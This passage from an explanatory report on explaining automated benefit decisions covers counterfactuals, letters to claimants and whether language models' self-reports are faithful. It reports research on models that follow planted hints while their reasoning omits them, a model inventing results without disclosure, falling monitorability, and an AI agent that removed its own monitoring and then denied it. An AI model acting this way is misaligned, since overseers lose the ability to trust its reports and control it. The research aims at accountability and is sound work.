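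Another kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they fit a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but reach different decisions about the same person. Suppose 30 out of 100 such models would release a person's payment and 70 would hold it. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on which decision is right, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

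This evidence might not help the first claimant, because all 100 models would receive the same false 2,800 and could easily all agree on the hold. The proof assumes that the inputs are correct, so an agency should check the record before it counts models.

The remaining kind of evidence concerns facts that aren't inputs to the model, so an official has to weigh them. For example, the claimant with two jobs could send in the contract for the second job, and perhaps a letter from the council showing that it rehoused them twice after a flood.

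A counterfactual can help people work out which facts to bring when they contest a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the hypothetical example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue. Yaojun learns that the rating would have been different for a non-vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply. Yaojun would need some medical knowledge to realise this, and the paper therefore recommends giving people a case worker who can suggest what to test.

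Some honest people will have no such evidence. Suppose the fraud score is well calibrated, so that 73 out of every 100 people who score 0.73 are committing fraud. The agency would still be holding the payments of the other 27, who are honest. It accepted such errors when it set the cut-off at 0.6, and it has to defend that choice separately from any explanation of the score.

What-if access also has risks. Someone who knows the general form of the agency's formula could recover all three of its numbers from three well-chosen queries. Larger models require more queries, but *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* warns that people could use repeated queries to reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information. It proposes letting people choose a limited number of questions. The first claimant needs to ask only one question, whether the hold would remain with an income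 of 1,400.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this. The rights to see one's own data and to express a point of view fit the proposal well. Access to a what-if tool or the results of rival models depends on a broader reading of the right to an explanation. The counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* comes close to a what-if answer, but the organisation would still choose which question to answer.

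For the March hold, the agency could combine the model's inputs with their provenance:

| Input | Recorded value | Source | Effect of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March income | 2,800 | Pay record P-881, received twice | With 1,400, the score is 0.12 and there is no hold |
| February income | 1,400 | February pay record | None needed |
| Recent moves | 2 | Address history | With one move, the score is 0.50 and there is no hold |

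The source column shows that one pay record arrived twice, which the Shapley values and counterfactuals could not show. Before holding a payment, the agency could also send the claimant the first three columns and ask whether the figures are right. The claimant could then have answered in March, before losing any money.

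## Whether a language model can report why it acted

Suppose the benefits agency has a language model read the file of each person who complains and recommend whether to lift the hold. The first claimant's file contains the recorded income of 2,800, the two moves and a line from the fraud program, "Suspected fraud". The model recommends keeping the hold. When an official asks why, it answers that the claimant's income doubled in a month without explanation.

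That answer is a *self-report*, a language model's own statement of why it said or did something. It is fluent and fits the file, but the model might have made the same recommendation about anyone whose file contained the words "Suspected fraud". In that case the self-report is not faithful, and the official cannot tell by reading it.

### Reasoning before an answer and accounts after it

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model produces each token based on the text before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer.

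An account given afterwards cannot have affected the recommendation. When the official asks why the model made it, the model produces new text from the file, the recommendation and the question. It could produce a similar account of a recommendation that another program wrote.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still mislead. The model computes its answer in its *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, and the written reasoning may not mention everything that influenced them. The answer may also not depend on the written reasoning at all.

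*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often the answers of 16 models depended on the reasoning steps they wrote. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason using rewards, 74 to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions. An unnecessary step can still be correct, since a model may not need any reasoning to see that a film review is negative, but a reader would be wrong to assume that the step decided the answer.

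### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by asking the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and an honest account should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that cues such as answers suggested by a supposed expert swayed the models Turpin's team tested, but the models' written reasoning never mentioned those cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two newer models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily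 an honest one. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young's own experiment covered 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. Five of the hints were written statements, and these changed 10,276 answers to the one they suggested. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

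| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

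The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did little to predict its rate.

These figures are much better than those from 2025, but they do not prove that models have improved. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 39% in the earlier test and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. A different grading method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance.

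People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. A keyword search found references to the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but part of it may exist because the instructions told the models to select one answer and did not ask for their reasons. Either way, an agency that saves only the final answer will lose much of the evidence.

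*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with a different argument. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter.

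Newer models can be harder to check. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's document on GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored, compared with earlier models.

### Whether models can observe themselves

A model might have some knowledge of its own activations even if its written reasoning omits things. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets conditions for crediting a model with such knowledge. The model's report must be accurate and must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model also must not have worked out the answer from its own earlier text.

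Lindsey tested this by planting "thoughts" in a model's activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was asked to talk about dust, then subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the activations during a separate conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A success counted only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have read its own output.

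Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection, nor did the other released models. Some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusing requests, raised many false alarms. Even the successful reports may contain invented details, since Lindsey could not verify Claude's descriptions of the thought as a feeling or a vivid image.

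What a model reports depends heavily on how people ask. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with an open model. The model detected them 0.3% of the time, and 39.9% of the time after they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%. A model's denial that anything influenced it is therefore weak evidence that nothing did.

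In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found evidence that two small groups of components help produce these reports in three families of models. One group influences whether the model reports a change, and the other, in a later layer, helps select which position in the text it names. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) identifies no earlier study that combined all the controls it proposes, which include random disturbances of equal impact and an observer who sees only the text.

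Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the official's question. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant it. Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's account evidently drew on its earlier internal state, which an outside reader could not have done. But the account was wrong, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

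Noticing an inserted word is also much simpler than identifying why a file led to a particular recommendation. The experiments show that a model's self-reports can have some basis in its internal state, but they don't show that a particular reason the model gives is true.

### People's mistaken reasons

People also sincerely give wrong reasons for their actions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their reasons from general ideas about what would make sense, as an onlooker might.

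In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed one, they often explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the face in their hand had. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and Claude's acceptance of "bread" looks much like it.

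For the agency, the comparison means that a reason can be false even when an official or a model states it confidently, and that a false reason is not necessarily a lie.

The comparison fails on testing, because the agency can run the same model again on a changed file as often as it likes, while nobody can return a shopper to the same state of mind and move the stockings.

### Training models to describe themselves

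Training can make some self-reports more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) taught GPT-4o to make choices for 100 characters, such as one choosing between condos and another between refrigerators. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five features, such as ceiling height, and the model saw only examples of the resulting choices. The team then asked the model how heavily it was weighing each feature, in a new conversation that included none of the past choices.

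The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights the model really used, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was only 0.10 for GPT-4o without this training, so the trained model was not just guessing what most people want. After the team trained the model on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. This second round of training also improved its reports about preferences it already had. These are general weights, though, and a model could report them well without being able to identify what decided a particular case.

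Researchers disagree about whether a model has better access to its own workings than an outsider does. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports training several models to describe what activates internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 76 out of 100 on its own features, while Qwen3-8B, from a different family, scored 70. The paper treats this as evidence that a model does have better access to itself. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 77, so the advantage may come largely from similar internals, which closely related models share.

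Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage in predicting behaviour. They looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused the responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code did not produce. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 was wrong.

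Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of these experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. But when two small models were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The training seems to have taught them facts about how a model behaves, which another model can learn equally well.

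Training models to give reasons in their own words worked less well. A large model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, while a small model's did not improve. On ordinary behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what would happen but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An agency that trains its model this way could get self-reports that sound better but are no more accurate.

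Other researchers train models to report their faults. Some reward reasoning that mentions a hint only when the hint affected the answer. Karvonen and colleagues point out that one such method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. In 2025 OpenAI trained a model to write a separate confession after its answer and rewarded the confession only for honesty, so reporting a fault did not reduce the model's reward. Such training could help when a model has information that it broke a rule, but is less likely to help when it has no accurate information about what influenced it.

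### Reading the activations directly

Researchers can also examine a model's activations instead of relying on its self-report. One tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, has two parts. The first describes a set of activations in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. The description therefore has to contain information about the activations, but it does not have to identify causes. *Activation Oracles* (2025) studies another tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

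In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used hints to test the autoencoders. They showed the small model Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a question with the square beside a wrong answer. They chose 438 cases where the square had misled the model and 438 where it would have given the same wrong answer anyway. A language model then tried to distinguish the two groups using the autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations. Its score improved early in the autoencoder's training and then stopped improving, and better designs did not raise it. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen3-8B would have done without the hint.

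The autoencoders can also reveal some invented facts. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete, and kept the cases where it made up a result without disclosing this. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without invented results, the method raised a false alarm about 1% of the time. The method's success rate varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare designs.

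A 1% false-alarm rate can be a problem if invented facts are rare. Suppose 50 of the agency's 10,000 letters contain one and the tool catches half of them. It will correctly flag 25 letters and wrongly flag about 100, so only one flagged letter in five will contain an invented fact. The tool would help the agency decide which letters to check, but a flag alone would prove little.

The results are worse for explaining ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the response. Its predictions did not improve when it could use autoencoders, activation oracles or a third tool that splits activations into labelled components. The tools usually detected the feature that caused the behaviour and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause for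 only 0.6% of the edits that changed the response.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model gives false reasons for its decisions. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some models gave the true rule as their reason, some gave no reason, and some confidently gave a false one. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by each model and had to predict others. When the reasons were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internals. When they were false or missing, methods that measure how strongly each input affects the output improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. An agency does not know in advance whether its model gives true reasons, so it needs a test that works in either case.

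### Testing a self-report

The official can use the model's answer to decide what to investigate, but should not treat it as proof of why the model acted, because it may be wrong. The official should save the answer along with any reasoning the model wrote beforehand, and note which came first.

The next step is to compare the self-report with the record. The file contained an income of 2,800, so the model did not invent the figure. This check matters especially for claims about actions, which a log kept outside the model can disprove. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had removed a program's monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

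The record shows that the income was in the file, but not that it affected the recommendation. To find out, the agency changes the factor the model cited and runs the model again. It should also test influences the model did not mention, because the hint experiments show how often models leave them out. Here are some invented results:

| File given to the model | Recommended keeping the hold |
|---|---|
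| Original | 27 of 30 |
| Claimant's reference number changed | 27 of 30 |
| Income changed to 1,400 | 25 of 30 |
| "Suspected fraud" removed | 4 of 30 |
| Income changed and "Suspected fraud" removed | 2 of 30 |

Changing the income lowers the rate by 7 percentage points, while removing "Suspected fraud" lowers it by 77. In their evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues counted a change of at least 50 points as a real effect and one of 15 or less as no effect. By that standard, the self-report was wrong and the model was mainly repeating the fraud program's result, so its recommendation gives the agency no independent reason to keep the hold.

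The other rows help prevent mistakes. Changing the reference number tests whether any small edit would alter the result. Changing both factors together covers cases where either alone would be enough to produce the result, as with the wrong income and the hold. Each edit must also leave the file consistent. If the agency changes the income total to 1,400 but leaves two pay records of 1,400 beneath it, the model may react to the contradiction.

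Thirty runs are needed because a language model can give different answers to the same file. They show what usually sways the model on this file, but they cannot prove what decided the original run. The expense is modest. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1 to $2 in fees for an AI investigator to run a series of such experiments, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

If the supplier has withdrawn the version of the model that made the recommendation, nobody can properly test the self-report. An official should then decide the complaint from the pay records, without relying on the model's recommendation or the reasons it gave.

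## Putting the answer into words a non-specialist can use

The agency can now work out why the claimant got nothing in March. It has the log, the trace of the calculation, the fraud score and the section of law behind each rule. If it sent all of that to the claimant, they would have a complete account but might still not know what had gone wrong.

### How people explain things to each other

Miller found that people explain an event to each other by picking one or two causes, sometimes out of an endless number, rather than giving the complete causal chain. They tend to pick whatever was unusual. The claimant's job, the payroll feed and the 30% rule all helped to produce the payment of 60, but they were there in February too. The only new cause in March was the repeated pay record.

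This habit can also mislead people. The official who blames the hold on the claimant's move in March has picked an unusual event that did not cause the hold. The agency should therefore choose only from causes it has already tested, even if something else in the file stands out.

Miller also found that people get more from causes than from probabilities. A statistic satisfies them only when a cause comes with it. Even if 73 out of 100 people with the claimant's score were committing fraud, that statistic would not explain how this claimant got that score.

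An explanation also depends on what the speaker thinks the listener already knows. A friend who knows the benefits system could just tell the claimant "they counted your pay twice", but somebody new to benefits would first need to learn that support falls as income rises. Miller draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation, which amount to saying only what you have evidence for, saying enough but no more, keeping to the point and being clear.

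Miller warns that the experts who understand a decision model best are poorly placed to judge how useful an explanation is to a layperson.

### The questions people actually ask

*Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (Droste, Deters and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 84 people in early 2023 about the three programs each had used most recently. Among other things, the researchers asked what had confused or frustrated people. They didn't ask whether people wanted explanations, because people tend to say yes. They found 315 needs for explanation in the answers.

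| What people wanted explained | Share | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the program | 50.5% | How do I sort my email into folders automatically? |
| Why the program behaved as it did | 30.2% | Why can't I see the events in a shared calendar? |
| What a term or feature means | 8.6% | What is "experimental sharpening"? |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | Which of my personal data does the program store? |
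| The layout of the screen | 3.5% | Why did the buttons move after the update? |

Only 4.8% of the needs concerned an algorithm, though most research on explainable AI is about algorithms. About 16% concerned unexpected behaviour, as the claimant's question does.

Droste and colleagues recruited people through networking sites and a notice board at their institution, and most of the programs were everyday ones such as messengers and streaming services. They counted questions without weighing how much depended on the answers, so the small share of questions about algorithms doesn't mean that those questions are unimportant. The large share of "how do I" questions is still a useful warning to an agency, because a claimant who understands the mistake still has to find out how to get it corrected.

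In *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021) argue that users need an explanation when a system doesn't do what they expected. In one of their invented smart-home scenarios, Bob turns on the dishwasher at 7 pm and nothing happens, because he once set a rule to save electricity between 6 and 9. In another, Alice's coffee machine won't start because it has run out of beans. Both machines failed to start, but Bob needs to know about a rule he can change, and Alice needs to know that the machine is out of beans. Sadeghi and colleagues expect people to need explanations more when a system's behaviour is complex, rare or costly, and a payment of zero is all three for the claimant.

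### From the trace to a reply

The agency should first establish what the claimant is comparing the payment with. This claimant made that clear by asking why they got 0 and not 480. Someone who writes only "why is my payment so low?" may be comparing it with last month's payment, the amount in an earlier letter or what a neighbour gets. The agency's program can list these alternatives and let the person choose one, much as the Whyline lets programmers choose a question from a menu.

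Specifying the contrast also reduces the work because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) points out, the explainer does not need to know all the causes. The agency can explain the missing 480 without knowing why the payroll feed sent duplicate data.

Next, the agency chooses among the causes it has confirmed. It should prefer those that the claimant can check or do something about:

| Cause | Can the claimant check it? | Can the claimant act on it? |
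|---|---|---|
| The program counted pay record P-881 twice | Yes, against a payslip | Yes, by asking for a correction |
| Two changes of address raised the score | Yes, from memory | Only if the agency has a move wrong |
| Support falls by 30% of income above 1,000 | Yes, in the published law | No |
| The program has no check for repeated record numbers | No | No |

The duplicate record clearly comes first. The letter should mention the addresses in a sentence, because they raised the score and the claimant might hear about them later. The agency can explain the missing check to anyone who asks. But it should not use this method to hide its own faults, so the letter must say that the agency did the double counting.

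The letter also has to separate what the agency knows from what it infers. The agency knows that two records with the same number arrived. It infers that they describe one payment, and it does not yet know why the record came twice. Ordinary phrases such as "we think" and "we do not know yet" are enough, and a percentage would add nothing.

Extra detail should be available on request. Some claimants will want the full calculation, and their advisers may want the inputs to the fraud score, but putting all of it in the letter would make the payslip figure hard to find.

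Finally, the letter should explain how to object: whom to contact, what to send and by when, and what will happen next. It should also name the agency, not "the system", as the decision-maker. Kolarova and Schmude point out that people see a decision-making system as reflecting the intentions and values of the institution that uses it. A claimant who reads "the system determined" will reasonably suspect that the agency is avoiding responsibility.

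### Two letters to the claimant

Here is an accurate reply, which this comparison will call the technical letter:

> The Agency assessed your March entitlement under sections 3, 4, 5 and 9. It withheld payment because the risk model returned a score of 0.73, above the cut-off of 0.60. Income variation (0.43) and address changes (0.28) contributed most to the score. One fewer address change would have brought the score below the cut-off. You have a right of review.

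Every sentence in the letter is true, but the claimant can do almost nothing with any of them. The letter omits the figure of 2,800, so the claimant has nothing to compare with a payslip. The two contributions are correct Shapley values, but few people could say what 0.43 of a score means. The sentence about addresses is a valid counterfactual, but it draws attention away from the error, as counterfactuals can. A claimant might well conclude that they lost their money for moving house. The letter also omits the formula's result of 60, so the claimant could successfully challenge the hold and still be 420 short.

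The plain letter uses the same record:

> You asked why we paid you 0 for March and not 480. We counted your income as 2,800 by adding up two pay records of 1,400. Both have the number P-881, so we think we counted one payment twice. This cut your support from 480 to 60. It also made your income look as if it had doubled since February, which raised a fraud score, and we stopped the other 60. Two changes of address in the year to February added to the score, but they would not have stopped your payment on an income of 1,400. If you earned 1,400 in March, you can call us or return the enclosed form by 31 May. A photo of your payslip will help, but you do not have to explain what went wrong. An official with the power to change the decision will reply within ten days, and if you are right we will pay you 480. If you did earn 2,800, your support is 60, and you can object to our stopping it in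 the same way. We do not know yet why the record reached us twice. You can ask us for both records, the full calculation and everything that went into the fraud score.

This letter is more than twice as long as the technical one, but the claimant can act after reading the second paragraph. The letter would also help if the agency had guessed wrong, because the claimant with two jobs would check their payslips, see that 2,800 was correct and know that only the hold was worth disputing.

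A program could fill in most of this from the log, with one template for each common cause. If a language model writes the letter instead, the agency should check every figure and stated cause against the log before sending it.

### Four ways to measure whether it worked

The plain letter looks better, but that is only the judgment of somebody who already knows what happened. Researchers test explanations in several ways, and a good result on one measure may hide a bad one on another:

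| Measure | What the agency could ask | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Was the letter clear and fair? | A polite letter may give a false reason |
| Comprehension | What income did we use, and where did we get it? | People can understand a false account perfectly |
| Prediction | What would we pay on an income of 1,500? | A person can know the rule and miss the wrong figure |
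| Successful challenge | Did people with wrong decisions get them corrected? | Some wrong decisions never come to light |

The answer to the prediction question is 450. Someone who gets it right understands the formula, which helps them plan, but may still not know that the agency used the wrong income.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those designs forced people to think, for example by making them wait to see the AI's explanation. An agency that chose its letters by customer satisfaction could therefore choose the one that helps readers least.

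### Do explanations help people understand?

The evidence on comprehension is fairly encouraging. In 2009 the computer scientists Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation, then tested their understanding. Explaining why the system did something improved understanding and increased trust. Explaining why it did not do something else led to poorer understanding, though people still performed adequately.

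That result matters for the claimant, who wants to know why the answer was 0 and not 480. The plain letter gives the steps that led to 0 and the figure that would have led to 480.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a language model turned SHAP values into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the raw values in 93% of cases, and objective tests tended to show much better understanding of the model. However, the stories did not change how often people agreed with the AI's decision.

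### Explanations and wrong advice

Many more experiments test whether an explanation helps a person decide when to follow an AI's advice. The participants are more like the agency's official than the claimant, but their mistakes are relevant to both.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, so that people couldn't do well just by copying it. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that had influenced the AI most.

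On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations written by a human expert did no better.

The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI was right, explanations tended to make people more accurate because they accepted its answer more often. For the same reason, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy for people to see.

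Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that people might reasonably choose to trust an AI when checking its explanation takes as much work as doing the task themselves. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. In an easy maze, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort than checking the AI's explanation, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Simpler explanations helped more, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

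*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a table of 29 experimental results. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, for instance by following a path through a maze, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the 24 results where the explanation didn't allow this, 21 showed no such gain, and the gain in the other three might have come from the AI's answers and confidence scores alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were published, and five results is a small sample.

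Fok goes further and argues that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters if it lets people check the answer. That is reasonable for somebody solving a maze, but not for the claimant, who needs to know what the agency did as well as whether the result was right. An official who wrote "our income figure may be wrong, please check your payslip" would prompt the right check, but could leave the claimant unaware of the fraud score.

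The plain letter fits both findings. The claimant could not easily work out from scratch which of the agency's steps went wrong, but can compare 2,800 with a payslip in seconds. Nobody can check "income variation (0.43)" without access to the model.

### Explanations from a chatbot

Language models can now explain a decision fluently in any tone. Marusich and colleagues varied the tone of explanations in a study of 320 people, who judged from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word, as in a chatbot.

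None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. With a prediction alone, 30% of people were more accurate than the AI. This fell to 22.5% with a mildly persuasive explanation and 23.8% with an extremely persuasive one, though the drop could be due to chance.

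In a 2025 experiment, Gaole He and colleagues compared a dashboard of explanations with an assistant that people could question in conversation. The assistant gave people a better understanding of the AI and raised their trust in it. But users of both relied too much on the AI's advice, and a version of the assistant powered by a large language model made this worse.

Two of the five successes in Fok's table involved interactive explanations, so conversation can help when people use it to test an answer. The agency's safest use of a chatbot is probably to let claimants ask for particular records, such as the two copies of P-881, and to show the record itself beside any summary.

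But people who trust an AI may not look at the record. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the underlying evidence. Both correlations were small, at 0.26 and −0.29. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The agency should put the key evidence in the letter rather than behind a link, where the most trusting claimants would be least likely to see it.

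### Empty reasons and false confidence

Trust can rise even when an explanation gives no information. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published an experiment in which somebody asked to go ahead of people waiting at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everybody at a photocopier. When the person had 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without this empty reason, and 42% agreed if the person said they were in a rush.

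Fok reports a similar result for AI, where giving an explanation increased trust whatever its quality. The photocopier experiment suggests that people examine a reason more closely when more is at stake. If so, an empty letter may be less likely to satisfy a claimant who has lost a month's income than someone rating it in a survey, but an agency should not rely on that.

People also overrate how much they understand, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In their 2002 study, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after having to write out how the devices worked. A claimant who ticks "I understood this letter" may also be overrating their understanding.

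*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a related gap between confidence and accuracy. People answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study needs repeating with more people.

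### When an explanation puts people off appealing

The study closest to the claimant's situation concerns courts. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with an AI's help. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, some an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and some no explanation. *ResponseSource's People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) gives the results on seven-point scales:

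| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers concluded that explanations build trust by making the process seem fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

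Treating people with respect is good in itself, and someone who has lost fairly may be spared a stressful appeal. But if the decision is wrong, a person who feels respected and doesn't appeal is worse off than one who gets angry and appeals. The participants imagined a case, so they had no payslip or other evidence that could reveal a mistake, and the study measures only how explanations affect people who can't check them. It can't show whether the people who lost interest in appealing had weak cases.

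Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly, and half of all claimants appeal when they get no explanation. A reassuring explanation reduces appeals to 40% in both groups. A checkable one raises them to 90% among people with wrong decisions and reduces them to 30% among the rest:

| Explanation | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against right decisions | Total appeals | Wrong decisions nobody challenges |
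|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Reassuring | 80 | 320 | 400 | 120 |
| Checkable | 180 | 240 | 420 | 20 |

An agency that counted only appeals would slightly prefer the reassuring explanation, even though it leaves six times as many wrong decisions unchallenged. Fewer appeals are a benefit only if the people who stop appealing had received correct decisions.

*Nuffield Foundation's AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting affected the person whose case it handled. The evaluations mostly covered efficiency and task performance, with much less on comprehension and fairness.

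### Testing the two letters

The agency could compare its letters before sending either to a real claimant. It would recruit people who resemble its claimants and give each a small file containing payslips, an address history and a letter. Half would get the file of the claimant with one job, whose recorded income is wrong. The other half would get a file with two payslips of 1,400, for which an income of 2,800 is correct. Both groups would decide only whether to dispute the income figure, to isolate the effect on that figure.

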